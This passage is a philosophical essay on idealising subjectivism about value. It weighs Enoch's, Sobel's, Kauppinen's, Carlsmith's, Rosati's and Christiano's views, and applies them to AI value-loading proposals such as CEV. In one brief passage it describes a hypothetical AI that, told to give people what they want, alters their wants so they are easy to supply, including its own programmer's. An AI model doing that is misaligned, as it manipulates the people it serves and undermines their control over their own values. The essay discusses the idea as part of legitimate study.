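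A commenter under a blog post by exapologist (2013), *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, describes another reply from Street, which separates moral reasons from what someone has reason to do overall. Caligula's behaviour might then be immoral even though he has no reason to change it. The commenter points out that if Caligula is wicked regardless of anyone's attitudes, then moral truths don't depend on attitudes, and only truths about reasons do. This view is consistent, but it makes morality objective while allowing that someone like Caligula may have no reason to be moral.

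### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI, often called Clippy, whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would destroy a hospital if it needed the steel, but not out of cruelty. Carlsmith supposes that the programmers have written its aim in a particular slot in its software. We can then make Clippy as knowledgeable and intelligent as we like without changing the aim. Idealisation adds almost nothing in this case, because anyone who wants to know what is valuable relative to Clippy can read the aim in the slot.

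According to idealising subjectivism, paperclips are valuable relative to Clippy in the same sense that our children's happiness is valuable relative to us. We are less tempted to call Clippy irrational than we are the Tuesday man. The symmetry between Clippy and us bothers people because we think happiness really is more important than paperclips, not just more important to us.

Yudkowsky tried to make sense of this thought in a series of blog posts in 2008, without assuming that moral facts are written into the universe. He proposed that "right" names a fixed standard, the one human beings now use. The standard is very complicated and includes happiness, freedom, fairness and much else, along with the kinds of argument that would lead us to refine our views about them.

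Yudkowsky explains the idea in one of these posts, "Morality as Fixed Computation", by comparing two calculators. One works out the sum of 2 and 3. The other works out what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so whatever it displays is correct. The first can go wrong because its question isn't about itself. Yudkowsky thinks moral questions are like the sum. When we ask whether it would be right to push someone off a bridge, we are asking about things like whether that person would be hurt, not about what we will end up approving of.

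Suppose a pill would make everyone enjoy murder and approve of it. After taking it, people would say "murder is right", but they would be using "right" for a different standard. Murder would still be wrong by the standard we now mean by "right", which is a good reason not to take the pill. This matters for AI design because an AI told to give people whatever they want might change them to want something easy to supply. Yudkowsky's post describes an AI that does this to its own programmer.

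On Yudkowsky's account, then, what is right would not change if our attitudes changed. But morality still depends on our attitudes in another way, because they determine which standard the word "right" names. If our ancestors had evolved with different drives, we would now use "right" for something else. Yudkowsky can say that we would then be pursuing things that aren't right, but that judgment relies on our actual meaning of the word.

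Clippy can do the same. It would refuse a pill that would make it love children, because it would then make fewer paperclips. If every paperclip maximiser took the pill, Clippy could still say that they had all stopped doing what they should, meaning by "should" whatever leads to the most paperclips. Yudkowsky answers that Clippy is asking about paperclips, not about what is right, so it doesn't disagree with us about what is right, and its answers may well be correct. This is consistent, but it means that we and Clippy are talking about different subjects even when we are fighting over the same steel.

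Carlsmith calls such moves "semantic dances". We can define our words so that a hedonist, who cares only about pleasure, speaks truly when he says that Clippy shouldn't make paperclips. We can even define them so that Clippy's claim that it should make them is false when the hedonist assesses it. Carlsmith thinks this changes little about the basic picture. He seems right about the dispute between us and Clippy, where neither side need be missing a fact. Yudkowsky's account is more useful to someone deciding whether to swallow the pill, because it explains why coming to approve of murder wouldn't make murder right.

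### Contingency and authority

Contingency doesn't usually bother us on its own. A father knows that he would have loved a different child if one had been born instead, but he doesn't conclude that it's wrong to love his daughter. The blogger exapologist takes a similar view of our basic values. Human beings have these values and not others because "that's just how we're made", but given that we have them, we have reasons that apply to us all.

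But the father doesn't expect strangers to love his daughter as he does. We do expect them not to torture her, and we think they have a reason not to, whatever they want. Perhaps the contingency of a value is a defect only when the value is claimed to have authority over agents who started with different ones. Some philosophers hope to justify such a claim by showing that all rational agents would converge on the same values.

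Without convergence, a subjectivist can still lock Caligula up to protect his victims, much as she would fence off a crocodile. Blaming him is harder. When we blame someone, we seem to imply that he had a reason to act differently, and on her view Caligula may not have had one. She may therefore have to give up some of her criticism of him.

If the Tuesday man's feelings change at midnight, he claims authority over his later self, who will hate what he has arranged. This makes him a weaker counterexample than he seems, even though he makes no claim over anybody else. The choice looks much less irrational in Indy's case, where no later self objects. The Agony Argument also gets much of its force from the fact that somebody will want the pain to stop.

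The brick-eater is harder to deal with in this way. Suppose he wants nothing except to eat bricks, bothers nobody, and enjoys his last brick as much as his first. He claims no authority over other people or his later self. A realist will still say that he has wasted his life, and many of us would agree. A subjectivist who accepted the postman spending ten minutes after lunch counting grass has to decide whether a lifetime of eating bricks is any different.

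## Why idealise at all?

The brick-eater would still want bricks however much he learned, so idealising him changes nothing, but most people would want different things if they knew more. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. If her good is whatever she wants, she ought to marry him, yet nearly everyone thinks the marriage would be bad for her. Subjectivists idealise so that they can agree. They take her good to be what she would want if she knew how the marriage would go, so she ought not to marry him.

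Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what justifies idealising a person's preferences. If a woman's wants make things good for her, it's not obvious why we should consult wants she doesn't have.

### The watch

Suppose you look at your watch to find out the time. You could make this method more reliable by changing the battery or cleaning the mechanism. These are improvements because the time doesn't depend on your watch. If the watch shows half past three at ten past four, it is wrong, and a new battery makes such errors less likely.

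Now suppose the watch's reading determined what time it was. If the watch showed half past three, it would be half past three, so a flat battery could never make the watch wrong. You would lose at least your original reason for changing the battery.

Most people would trust a calm, well-informed person's opinion about what is worth doing over a drunk's, because the calm person is more likely to be right. Enoch calls this the natural answer to why we idealise. A realist can give this answer because she thinks there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's responses. But an idealising subjectivist thinks the ideal person's responses are what make claims about value true, so she can't say that information brings those responses closer to the truth.

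Subjectivists could go back to actual desires, but then they have to say that the doomed marriage is good for the woman. If they keep the idealisation, they need a reason for it that doesn't treat desires as a way of finding out what is valuable. Enoch considers the reasons he can find in the literature, rejects nearly all of them, and challenges subjectivists to find another.

### Substitutes for the natural answer

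A subjectivist might say that she idealises because it gives the right results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, though the cases of Caligula and the Tuesday man count against this. But right results are easy to get. Suppose a theory says that your good is whatever you want, except for the items on a long list of counterexamples, such as bad marriages and glasses of petrol. With a long enough list, the theory would never be wrong, but nobody would take it seriously, because the exceptions are there only to save it. Enoch thinks subjectivists do something similar if they start with actual desires and idealise when these give bad results.

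Sobel doubts that this explains why so many good philosophers have idealised. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), he points out that critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. Someone rigging a theory to confirm what she already believed would be unlikely to choose an ideal whose answers she couldn't predict. This is a good reply to the accusation of rigging, but it doesn't yet give a reason to idealise.

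Another suggestion is that we idealise to leave room for mistakes. According to *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), if disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for you, you would already be as morally discerning as you could be, and reflection would be pointless. That is a good objection to using present attitudes as the standard, but almost any other standard would leave room for mistakes. Even if your good were whatever you would want after three espressos, you could be wrong about it before drinking them.

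Subjectivists also want a person's good to have some appeal to her. Williams thought that a person's reasons must be able to explain what she does, and Railton thought that her good must not be "intolerably alienating". Enoch objects that both ideas concern people as they actually are. A man who would long to be a monk if he had read every book in the Vatican may have no desire to be one now. Idealising therefore weakens the connection that made subjectivism attractive. Enoch suspects that if actual desires gave the right results, no subjectivist would idealise.

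Sobel replies that neither Williams nor Railton wanted a connection that tight. Williams wanted to allow that people sometimes aren't moved by reasons they have, which would be impossible if only actual motives could provide reasons. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for them to refuse the advice because the desires they would form after hearing it seemed alien. People can also feel alienated from desires they do have, as Harriet does from her wish that her colleague would suffer, so counting every actual desire is a poor way to avoid alienation. Sobel seems right, though the monastery, unlike the locals' advice, may not appeal to tastes the person already has.

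The remaining suggestion appeals to how people deliberate. If we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it fully, and we trust our reactions more when we have. David Lewis thought this practice supported his theory. Enoch thinks the best explanation of the practice is that people believe, perhaps falsely and perhaps without realising it, that careful imagining helps them detect values that exist independently of their reactions.

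An analogous case is a country where people settle moral questions by asking prophets, and take care to pick sober and honest ones. An atheist philosopher proposes that the right act is whatever an ideal prophet would recommend. His theory fits their practice, but they follow that practice only because they think prophets report God's wishes. Without God, it is hard to see why a prophet's sobriety should matter.

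Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't rule out one reply. A subjectivist may admit that ordinary people are realists, say that they are mistaken, and offer her theory as a replacement that preserves what is worth preserving. As Sobel notes, Lewis, Williams, Railton and Richard Brandt all offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so the concession exempts several of the best-known idealisers. But the atheist could also call his theory a replacement, and we would then ask him what prophets are good for. A subjectivist who gives this reply should be ready to explain what ideal selves are good for.

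If Enoch's argument succeeds, idealisation is ad hoc, but this doesn't show that subjectivism is false, because ad hoc additions to a theory are sometimes right. In the 1840s, Uranus's movements seemed to conflict with Newton's theory. Astronomers explained them by supposing that there was another planet, and they found Neptune. They later proposed a planet to explain Mercury's odd movements, but there wasn't one. Astronomers could check both proposals with a telescope. Nobody can check a theory of value that way, so it matters more whether the theory's parts have a rationale.

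### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel thinks Enoch has overlooked the best reason for idealising. Suppose a man has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but would love it if he tried it. It seems that eating some would be good for him. According to Sobel, we should ask what he would want if he knew what pineapple was like, because only then would his attitude be a response to pineapple as it is. Similarly, the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which is different from the one she would have.

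If the subjectivist's basic idea is that a thing is good for you because you want it, then it matters whether *that thing* is what you want. So on Sobel's view, the requirement that desires be informed comes from subjectivism itself.

He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The experimenters might have her rinse her mouth between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the same flavour every time. These precautions help her taste the ice cream itself, so the experimenters have good reason to take them even if they have no idea which flavour she will choose, and even if there is no flavour she ought to like.

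This directly answers the argument about the watch. The idealised person does have something independent to get right, but it is what pineapple tastes like, not how valuable pineapple is.

A critic could accept this about the marriage but not about the pineapple. If the woman doesn't want the marriage as it really is, her desire doesn't make it good for her. But this doesn't show that pineapple is good for the man because of a desire he has never had. To reach that conclusion, the subjectivist must hold that hypothetical desires can make things good for people, as actual desires were supposed to.

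She might avoid this by saying that the man already wants food he enjoys and doesn't know that pineapple would satisfy that desire. Donald Hubin holds a view of this kind, which counts only people's actual intrinsic desires (what they want for its own sake) and uses information to find out what would satisfy them. Enoch asks Hubin, too, to explain why some desires count and others don't. Sobel thinks this shows how odd Enoch's starting point is. If subjectivists had no right to favour any desires over others, they would have to count even the desire to drink a glass of petrol because you think it is gin, and hardly anyone has found that view attractive.

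In his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch again objects to philosophers who base normative facts on our responses but count only some of those responses. A critic can ask why a desire is better for being accurate about its object. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so a belief that misrepresents the world is defective, but Sobel agrees that desires are neither true nor false. He answers that a subjectivist who preferred the *less* accurate desires would owe us an explanation. This is fair, because someone who thinks that wanting a thing makes it good can hardly be indifferent to whether people know what they are wanting.

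The rationale has limits, some of which Sobel acknowledges. He defends it only for theories of a person's own good, though he thinks it extends to theories of reasons. It also depends on the idealised person being able to grasp what each option would be like, and in earlier work he doubted that this is always possible. For example, someone who has kissed many times can no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anyone would. Finally, the rationale justifies giving people only as much information as they need to picture their options accurately. Williams and Lewis didn't require a person to know everything either. Williams asked only that she have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine things fully.

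### Avoiding trouble

Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, thinks that Sobel's explanation covers at best one part of one kind of theory. Even if it shows why my desire for pineapple should be informed, it doesn't explain why moral judgements should be impartial. Kauppinen takes a more general answer from Hume and Adam Smith, who noticed that people who act on their first reactions get into trouble by their own standards. His examples are ill health, garish wallpaper, a broken marriage and a distrustful community.

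We idealise in different ways to avoid different kinds of trouble. If each of us judges other people only by how they affect us and our friends, we will quarrel endlessly, so for moral purposes we defer to someone who is informed, sympathetic and impartial. In choosing wallpaper, we would do better to defer to someone who has seen a lot of it and has no prejudices about it. To get what we want over a lifetime, we need to gather information and make our aims fit together. We do all this because we dislike the trouble, not because we think the impartial person or the experienced critic has detected an independent value.

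The watch example helps to show why this might work. Suppose a town defines local time as whatever the town hall clock shows. The clock can't be wrong, but people still have a reason to keep it running steadily, because otherwise they will miss each other for lunch. Enoch's argument rules out accuracy as a reason to repair the clock, but not this practical reason.

However, this reason is only as strong as people's wish to avoid the trouble. Caligula enjoys other people's trouble and is safe from most of it himself. Kauppinen can still call him wicked, because an impartial spectator would condemn him, but Kauppinen's account gives Caligula no reason of his own to consult the spectator. A realist will add that quarrels aren't what makes cruelty bad. That may be true, but Enoch asked for a reason to idealise that subjectivists could accept, and Kauppinen gives one.

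There is also an analogy with colour. On one common view, a tomato is red because it tends to look red to us. But we don't count how it looks under an orange street lamp, or to someone who is colour-blind. So it seems a property can depend on people's responses even though some of those responses don't count.

The analogy shows that subjectivists may ignore some reactions without becoming realists, but it doesn't establish that they should defer to an ideal self. Daylight and ordinary eyesight are normal rather than ideal, and we rely on them because they are common and let us agree about which tomatoes to pick. Being sober and rested is normal in this sense, but being fully informed is not. So the comparison gives us a reason to disregard what people want when they are drunk, but little reason to ask what they would want if they knew everything.

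Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have missed that idealisation can serve very different purposes within a subjectivist theory. He thinks subjectivism itself requires us to idealise people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. For example, a student who says she wants to be a doctor may never have asked herself whether she wants to treat patients or to please her parents. Helping her find out is quite different from turning her into someone with better aims, and a good reason to do one may not be a reason to do the other.

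### Eight mistakes

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* gives eight examples of people who seem to be making mistakes that idealisation would correct. Sobel's rationale for idealising is that information lets people want things as they really are. The table shows how far this rationale can justify each correction.

| Person | What they want or think now | What would change it | Does Sobel's rationale cover the change? |
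|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred | His puppy should be happy | Learning that the puppy is an unconscious robot | Yes |
| Betty | To support a cause | Learning that she mostly wants to impress a friend | Doubtful |
| Cindy | To raise average happiness | Learning what this aim implies | Mostly |
| Denny | To spend $10,000 on a piano instead of saving several lives | Imagining those lives more vividly | Partly |
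| Ernesto | Not to cut off his hand, though he will die under a boulder if he doesn't | Reflecting dispassionately | No |
| Francene | New York over San Francisco, San Francisco over Los Angeles, and Los Angeles over New York | Seeing that she keeps paying to swap one holiday for another | No |
| Giovanni | Three moral views that he finds inconsistent | Having to give one of them up | No |
| Harriet | Her colleague should suffer | Her own wish not to want this | No |

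Alfred makes an instrumental mistake, a mistake about how to get what he wants. He wants a conscious animal to be happy, and he would want this just as much after discovering that walks in the park make no difference to his robot. Carlsmith thinks Alfred is basically the only one of the eight who straightforwardly makes this kind of mistake, and wonders whether idealising subjectivism appeals to people partly because they confuse it with the familiar practice of correcting such mistakes.

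Sobel's rationale covers changes in ultimate aims as well as corrections of instrumental mistakes. Suppose Cindy wants to raise average happiness for its own sake. She then realises that, if everybody alive were in agony, creating more people in slightly milder agony would raise the average, so she decides to increase total happiness instead. She changes her ultimate aim because she has seen what she was in favour of. If she had seen the same implication and kept her aim, Sobel's rationale would support that too.

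Denny already knows that his $10,000 would be expected to save several lives. But Sobel adopts Henry Sidgwick's idea that a perfect forecast is "emotional as well as intellectual", and by that standard Denny may not fully grasp what he knows. By the same standard, he should also imagine thirty years of playing the piano. Sobel also describes a good forecast as an accurate idea of what an option would be like as part of one's own life, but Denny has failed to picture other people's lives.

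Betty may already have an accurate picture of the cause. Learning why she cares about it may embarrass her without showing that the cause is different from what she thought. Ernesto doesn't lack the relevant facts either. He knows he will die if he doesn't cut off his hand, and he has a very good idea of what cutting it off would be like, perhaps a better one than he would have when calm. Kauppinen's rationale suits Ernesto better, because he wants to live and his immediate reaction is about to kill him.

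Francene is wasting money, so she has a practical reason to give up her circular preferences. But that reason doesn't determine which preference she should drop, and she could know everything about all three cities and still not know which to choose. Giovanni has a similar problem. He thinks that you mustn't let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that you may buy such a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would give up the third belief. Someone else in his position might instead give up the second and decide not to buy the suit.

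Harriet wants her colleague to suffer, and she knows what that suffering would be like. In the example, the only thing that counts against this desire is her wish not to have it. Carlsmith asks why the wish should override the desire when "Both, after all, are just desires." Michael Smith had made a similar complaint about theories that let a desire about one's desires override a stronger desire. Kauppinen could reply that malice causes conflict and that no impartial spectator would endorse it. But then the case against Harriet's desire would depend on the spectator's view of malice, and her own wish would play no part in it.

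### The clauses of CEV

An idealising subjectivist could justify at least part of CEV. Fred's diamond is an easy case because Fred, like Alfred, wants something and is wrong about how to get it. Under Sobel's rationale, "knew more" can also cover things people have never thought of wanting, such as pineapple.

That reason doesn't obviously extend to everything an AI might know, which is what Arbital's version would give people. For that, Carlsmith suggests a different reason. With full information, you would already know everything the world could teach you, so you would never need to put off a decision in case you learned something new. He has some sympathy with this, but notes that someone who denies that facts can settle what to want for its own sake shouldn't expect more facts to settle it. With full information, Giovanni might know exactly what follows from each of his views and still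 have to choose between them.

"Thought faster" covers the man who would find a simpler way to fetch a banana if he had another week to think. It also covers Cindy, if she only needs time to work out what her principle implies. But people also use thinking time to resolve conflicts between their aims. Doing so may change what they ultimately want without teaching them anything new about the options, and Sobel's rationale doesn't determine how they should resolve those conflicts.

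The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" is much harder to justify in this way. Fred says he wants to murder Steve because Steve hurts people. If Steve didn't hurt people, more information would undermine Fred's plan. But if Steve does, and Fred understands exactly what killing him would involve, then only Fred's wish to be free of hatred counts against the murder, and he is in the same position as Harriet.

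Kauppinen's rationale gives us a reason to discount Fred's hatred, since murder is one of the worst forms of conflict. But it doesn't support the clause, which depends on what people wish to be. A young man caught up in a feud may wish he were more ruthless. Under the clause, we would then count what he would want if he were more ruthless, which would appall an impartial spectator.

The condition "had grown up farther together" mixes better information with other changes. If you had grown up with people from another country, you might have a more accurate idea of what their lives are like, and Sobel's rationale would support consulting that version of you. You would also have new friends, loyalties and tastes, none of which need correct a mistake. People form their views in company, which is a good reason for the AI to model the influence they actually have on one another, but it isn't clear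 that this justifies adding influence they never had. Perhaps Kauppinen could say that people who have to share a planet would quarrel less if they had grown up together.

The clauses about convergence and coherence set out when the AI should act on people's idealised wants. They don't idealise anyone further, so they need a different kind of defence, such as an appeal to caution or fairness. The clause about extrapolating "as we wish that extrapolated" gives people some say in how their own wants are extrapolated, which raises the question of how to choose between rival procedures.

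A robust realist who favours CEV doesn't need Sobel's or Kauppinen's arguments, because she can give the natural answer that idealising makes people more reliable judges of value. But then every clause of CEV has to make them more reliable. "Knew more" probably does. "More the people we wished we were" does so only if people tend to wish for the right things, and the young man in the feud doesn't wish for them.

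## Which idealisation procedure?

Even if Sobel and Kauppinen are right that subjectivists have good reasons to idealise, subjectivists still have to decide which ways of changing a person count as idealising her. If we tell Alfred that his puppy is a robot, he will stop worrying about whether it is happy. If we hit him on the head in the right place, he may come to love it as a robot. Either change would leave him with a settled attitude towards the robot.

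Clippy's programmers could easily choose a procedure, because they wrote its aim in a slot and could reject any change that altered the slot's contents. As Carlsmith points out in *On the limits of idealized values*, human beings have no such slot. We have a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs, many of which conflict, and subjectivists hoped that idealisation would turn the tangle into a definite set of values. They can't choose the procedure that leaves our values as they were, because on their view our values are whatever the procedure produces. They can't choose the procedure that is best at finding the truth about value either, because Enoch's natural answer isn't available to them.

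Carlsmith considers three ways a subjectivist might choose an idealisation procedure. They might look for one that is right for you whatever you think of it, use the one you now favour, or use the one you would favour if you were idealised.

### Knowing everything

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that is right for everyone. Loeb (1995) calls the thought behind it the "epistemic intuition" that what we would want if fully informed is an improvement on what we want in ignorance. This is easy to accept about a woman who is about to marry the wrong man and only needs to learn a few things about him. But knowing everything would take a memory and powers of thought far beyond any human's. Carlsmith imagines the result as a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

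This enormous Joe shows the ordinary Joe his ideal world, which is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. The machines compute something that ordinary Joe has no concept for. The enormous Joe says it is a bit like happiness, and mentions abstract jazz. It probably isn't conscious. Ordinary Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but the enormous Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

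Ordinary Joe would agree with his idealised self if he went through the same procedure, but he would also agree after sufficiently thorough brainwashing. We often trust experts whose reasoning we can't follow because we can judge their results. A patient trusts a surgeon because her other patients got better, and the patient knows what getting better is. Joe can't judge his idealised self this way, because the two disagree about what counts as a success.

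It is also hard to see why full information should have the same authority for every creature. Suppose you have to decide whether to put down an old dog that is in pain. What the dog would want if it knew everything seems irrelevant, because a being with that knowledge would have so little in common with the dog. Carlsmith asks what makes human beings different. One answer is that many of us, unlike dogs, already want to understand the world better. But this gives us no reason to idealise people who would rather keep a comforting illusion. The answer also relies on people's attitudes towards information, which this option was supposed to do without.

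Another difficulty is that true information can change people in ways they dread. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Imagine you are an altruist and learn that it would convert you too. A fully informed version of you would know the book, and would see your altruism as naive and the change as an education, though you would now call it brainwashing.

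A realist can say that one of you is right, but a subjectivist needs some other way to tell persuasion from manipulation. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that a way of changing someone's mind is suspect if it would have worked whatever the message was. A hypnotist who can make you believe anything fails this test. But so does an ordinary childhood, since people become attached to the town they grew up in and would have become attached to a different one if they had grown up there. And the novel may pass, because it might convert people only by what it says about egoism.

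Even harmless information may not settle a conflict between a person's ends. Arbital describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of the goodness of his heart. A printout of all his emotions would reveal a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and on Arbital's account, seeing it would change his mind. Perhaps it would, but the printout shows only that he is bitter. He would have to rely on something else he cares about to decide whether the bitterness discredits his campaign or whether people who wear green shoes deserve it.

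Philosophers therefore tend to add further conditions, such as empathy, calm, or a process of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. But someone has to decide how much empathy is ideal, and how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition about a case. We can't settle this by borrowing the standards of science, for the same reason that we couldn't use simplicity to show what was wrong with the Tuesday man's values. Carlsmith asks why our calm judgements should count for more than our heated ones. If we can't answer that from the facts, perhaps we should ask the person we are idealising.

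### Asking the person

CEV does something like this. It extrapolates people towards who they wish they were, and lets their views about extrapolation shape the process. This seems in the spirit of subjectivism. For example, if you trust yourself more after a night's sleep than in the middle of an argument, your rested self is the one to consult.

But people can be as divided about procedures as about everything else. A biologist who grew up in a devout family might think on some days that she would see most clearly after a month of prayer with the people who raised her, and on others trust only convictions that could survive a hostile seminar. She would like to settle this by the better method, but she can't decide which method is better. Carlsmith compares this kind of problem to telling a group that is divided about the best voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure.

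Perhaps she already has a settled way of making up her mind without knowing it, since there is something she would do in any fully described situation. But what she would do might depend on the weather or on what she had for breakfast. To treat some of these reactions as her real plan and the others as noise, we have to interpret her, and she may have no view about which interpretation is correct.

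Even if she does have a firm preference for the seminar, it's still not clear why that preference should have authority over all her others. Harriet's wish not to be cruel raised the same problem, but only for a single desire. A wish to be consistent can affect a person's whole life, since it may eliminate many of their other wishes entirely. Carlsmith suspects that there is more to say in favour of consistency, but he doesn't make the case.

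This approach also implies that you can't be wrong about which procedure to use, because your present preferences settle how we idealise you. Yet people often begin to doubt their favourite method of reflection when they discover that it would make them give up something they love. We also think that other people choose the wrong procedures. One man would like to fix his beliefs at nineteen and never hear another argument against them. Another is happy to look at a pattern of whirling lights that reprograms everyone who sees it. We want to tell them that they wouldn't choose these procedures if they were better informed. Subjectivists introduced idealisation so that they could say this about desires in general, and they would need a reason to exempt desires about procedures.

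### Asking the improved person

We can't identify the right procedure by asking which one your idealised self would choose, because your idealised self is whoever results from the right procedure. We would need to know which procedure is right before we could find out what that self would choose.

A more careful proposal is to look for a self-ratifying procedure, one endorsed by the self it produces. For a given person, let *E*(*p*) be the set of procedures endorsed by the self that procedure *p* produces. Then *p* is self-ratifying if and only if *p* is in *E*(*p*).

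To see how much this leaves undecided, suppose Nora, an altruist, has inherited some money and can idealise herself in three ways. In Seminar, she spends a year discussing ethics with people who disagree with her, and does not read Carlsmith's novel. In Novel, she reads it. In Vigil, she thinks alone for a month and hardly sleeps.

| Procedure *p* | What the resulting Nora wants to do with the money | *E*(*p*) | Is *p* in *E*(*p*)? |
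|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Give it to the poor | {Seminar} | Yes |
| Novel | Spend it on herself | {Novel} | Yes |
| Vigil | Bury it in the garden | {Seminar} | No |

The test rules out Vigil, because after a month without sleep even Nora thinks she should have gone to the seminar. But Seminar and Novel both pass, and she can't both give away all the money and spend it on herself. Each of the two resulting Noras thinks the other went wrong.

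Counting endorsements favours Seminar over Novel by two to one, but the result depends on which procedures we happened to list. If we add two more novels whose readers all endorse Novel, then Novel wins by three to two. It's also possible that no procedure is self-ratifying. For example, Seminar might make Nora endorse only Novel, Novel might make her endorse only Vigil, and Vigil might make her endorse only Seminar.

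The more common problem is that too many procedures pass the self-ratification test. If a procedure gives you new values, you will tend to approve of it because it led you to pursue them. A man brainwashed into wanting only paperclips will be grateful for the brainwashing, since without it he might have devoted his life to his family. Carlsmith concludes that self-ratification is too easy to achieve and has too little connection with what the person originally cared about.

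This matters for CEV because people's extrapolated views may lead the process to rewrite itself. In the table, a process that starts with Vigil will switch to Seminar and stay there, but one that starts with Novel will never leave it. Letting a procedure revise itself can eliminate procedures whose own results count against them, but which of the others we end up with may still depend on where we started.

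If we check each step of the reflection before accepting it, the check is also a piece of reasoning and may need checking too. Carlsmith imagines that what is valuable relative to him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, where they may take a step only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about it for a thousand years. He can't see why it should be ten copies and not a hundred, or a thousand years and not a billion.

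His complaint would apply even if reflection took no effort. On idealising subjectivism, the final output of reflection is supposed to make things valuable, so if another billion years would change the output, nothing outside the process determines which answer was closer. A surveyor, by contrast, can stop measuring a field at the nearest centimetre because the field has a length whether or not she goes on, and she knows roughly how far out she might be. We can hope that the output of reflection eventually stops changing, but that would be a lucky fact about human minds, and it can't be part of the definition.

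### A good ordinary day

Connie Rosati's "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996) offers a way to combine present and ideal selves. Internalism about a person's good is roughly the view that nothing can be good for you unless you are capable of caring about it. In Rosati's two-tier version, something can be good for you only if, under certain conditions, you would care about it for the sake of your actual self. You must also be someone who, under "ordinary optimal conditions", would care about what you would care about in the first conditions. Ordinary optimal conditions are roughly that you are awake, sober and calm, are thinking rationally, and aren't overlooking any information within easy reach.

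This leaves the choice of procedure to someone we recognise. Before reading the novel, on a day when she is thinking clearly, Nora can ask whether she cares what she would want after reading it. If she doesn't, the novel's effect on her has no bearing on her good. The brainwashed man's gratitude no longer counts, because the approval has to come from him as he was before the brainwashing. Ordinary Joe doesn't have to defer to a galaxy-sized mind unless he cares, when he is thinking clearly, what such a mind would want for him.

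Rosati also allows for some mistakes about procedures. A drunk man who agrees to look at the whirling lights may be wrong to do so, since he would have no interest in the results when sober. But most of us think a calm and sober person can be wrong too. A calm and sober slave owner might have heard about a procedure that would turn him into an abolitionist, and not cared at all about what he would want after it.

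The biologist may be just as torn on her good days as on her bad ones. Rosati can reply that she offers only a necessary condition, so she never promised to choose between prayer and the seminar. It's harder to explain why judgments made on good days should be final. Perhaps the reason is that people already prefer to make important decisions in these conditions, which makes them a less peculiar stopping point than the thousandth year of reflection. I think this is a real advantage, but it depends on how people happen to deliberate, and someone who trusts her feelings at three in the morning can ask why they don't count.

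### Small steps

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that we shouldn't accept just any self-ratifying procedure. He hopes to avoid the problem by taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". You might begin with an obviously helpful step, such as removing the threat of a destructive war, so that you can think about what is good without fighting for survival. The slightly better-placed person you have become would then decide what to do next.

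Self-ratification requires only that Nora's last self approve of what happened. On Christiano's approach, each self has to approve the step to the next, starting with Nora as she is now, so the hypnotist can't begin without her approval.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) had already tried to specify a long process of reflection precisely enough to give to a machine. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states the general idea that the score of a possible world is how good I would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises Christiano's proposal in two steps. You make a mathematical model of one human brain, and you describe an environment in which that brain can spend centuries reflecting on what is good. This imaginary person's decisions then determine the AI's goal.

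Instead of running the simulation, the AI only needs to reason about how it would turn out, much as a mathematician can estimate the number of primes below some enormous number without counting them. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

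The proposal fixes a starting point and leaves the later steps to the person inside. In a LessWrong discussion of it, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano explains that this person would have unlimited computing power. He would probably make himself a pleasant place to work, then create a community of colleagues, perhaps from copies of himself or simulations of worlds like Earth. Other participants worried that his early choices would influence all the later ones, or that he would create attractive company and put off the question indefinitely. Christiano himself raised the stranger problem that the person would soon realise he was hypothetical, and might then change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

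*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano has formalised how to delegate the extrapolation of values to simulated people, but not how to extrapolate them. The post recommends identifying the procedure humans use to make decisions and idealising it by its own criteria. This would be more informative, but it assumes that the criteria agree, and the biologist's don't. Christiano's simulated person can at least respond to conflicts that nobody foresaw. But if the facts don't settle how the biologist should resolve them, the simulated person will have to choose as well, and he won't learn how simply by having more time.

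Small steps also have a weakness that self-ratification doesn't, because someone can approve of every step without approving of the overall result. A man at a party approves of having one more drink, then another, and after six he approves of driving home. He approved of each decision when he made it, but the man who arrived at the party would have been horrified. We could let the original self veto the final result, but he would have to understand it, and ordinary Joe couldn't.

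Christiano acknowledges other limits. He thinks that even apparently simple improvements involve value judgements, because a person isn't a single coherent entity, and different ways of idealising her could balance her conflicting desires differently. He compares this to groups, where early steps can change who has the power to take later ones. He also expects the method to become much less useful once it has dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems, leaving hard questions about which idealisations are best and, eventually, about what is good.

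He can make these admissions because he treats the method as a heuristic and agrees that it doesn't work as a definition. If you only want better advice than you could give yourself today, you don't need to explain why you stopped after twelve steps. Carlsmith replies that he would find it reasonable to defer to such a process, even about how to continue idealising. So small steps help someone who proposes CEV as a sensible thing to build. They help an idealising subjectivist much less, since she has to say which sequence of steps makes something valuable.

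### Designing the reflection

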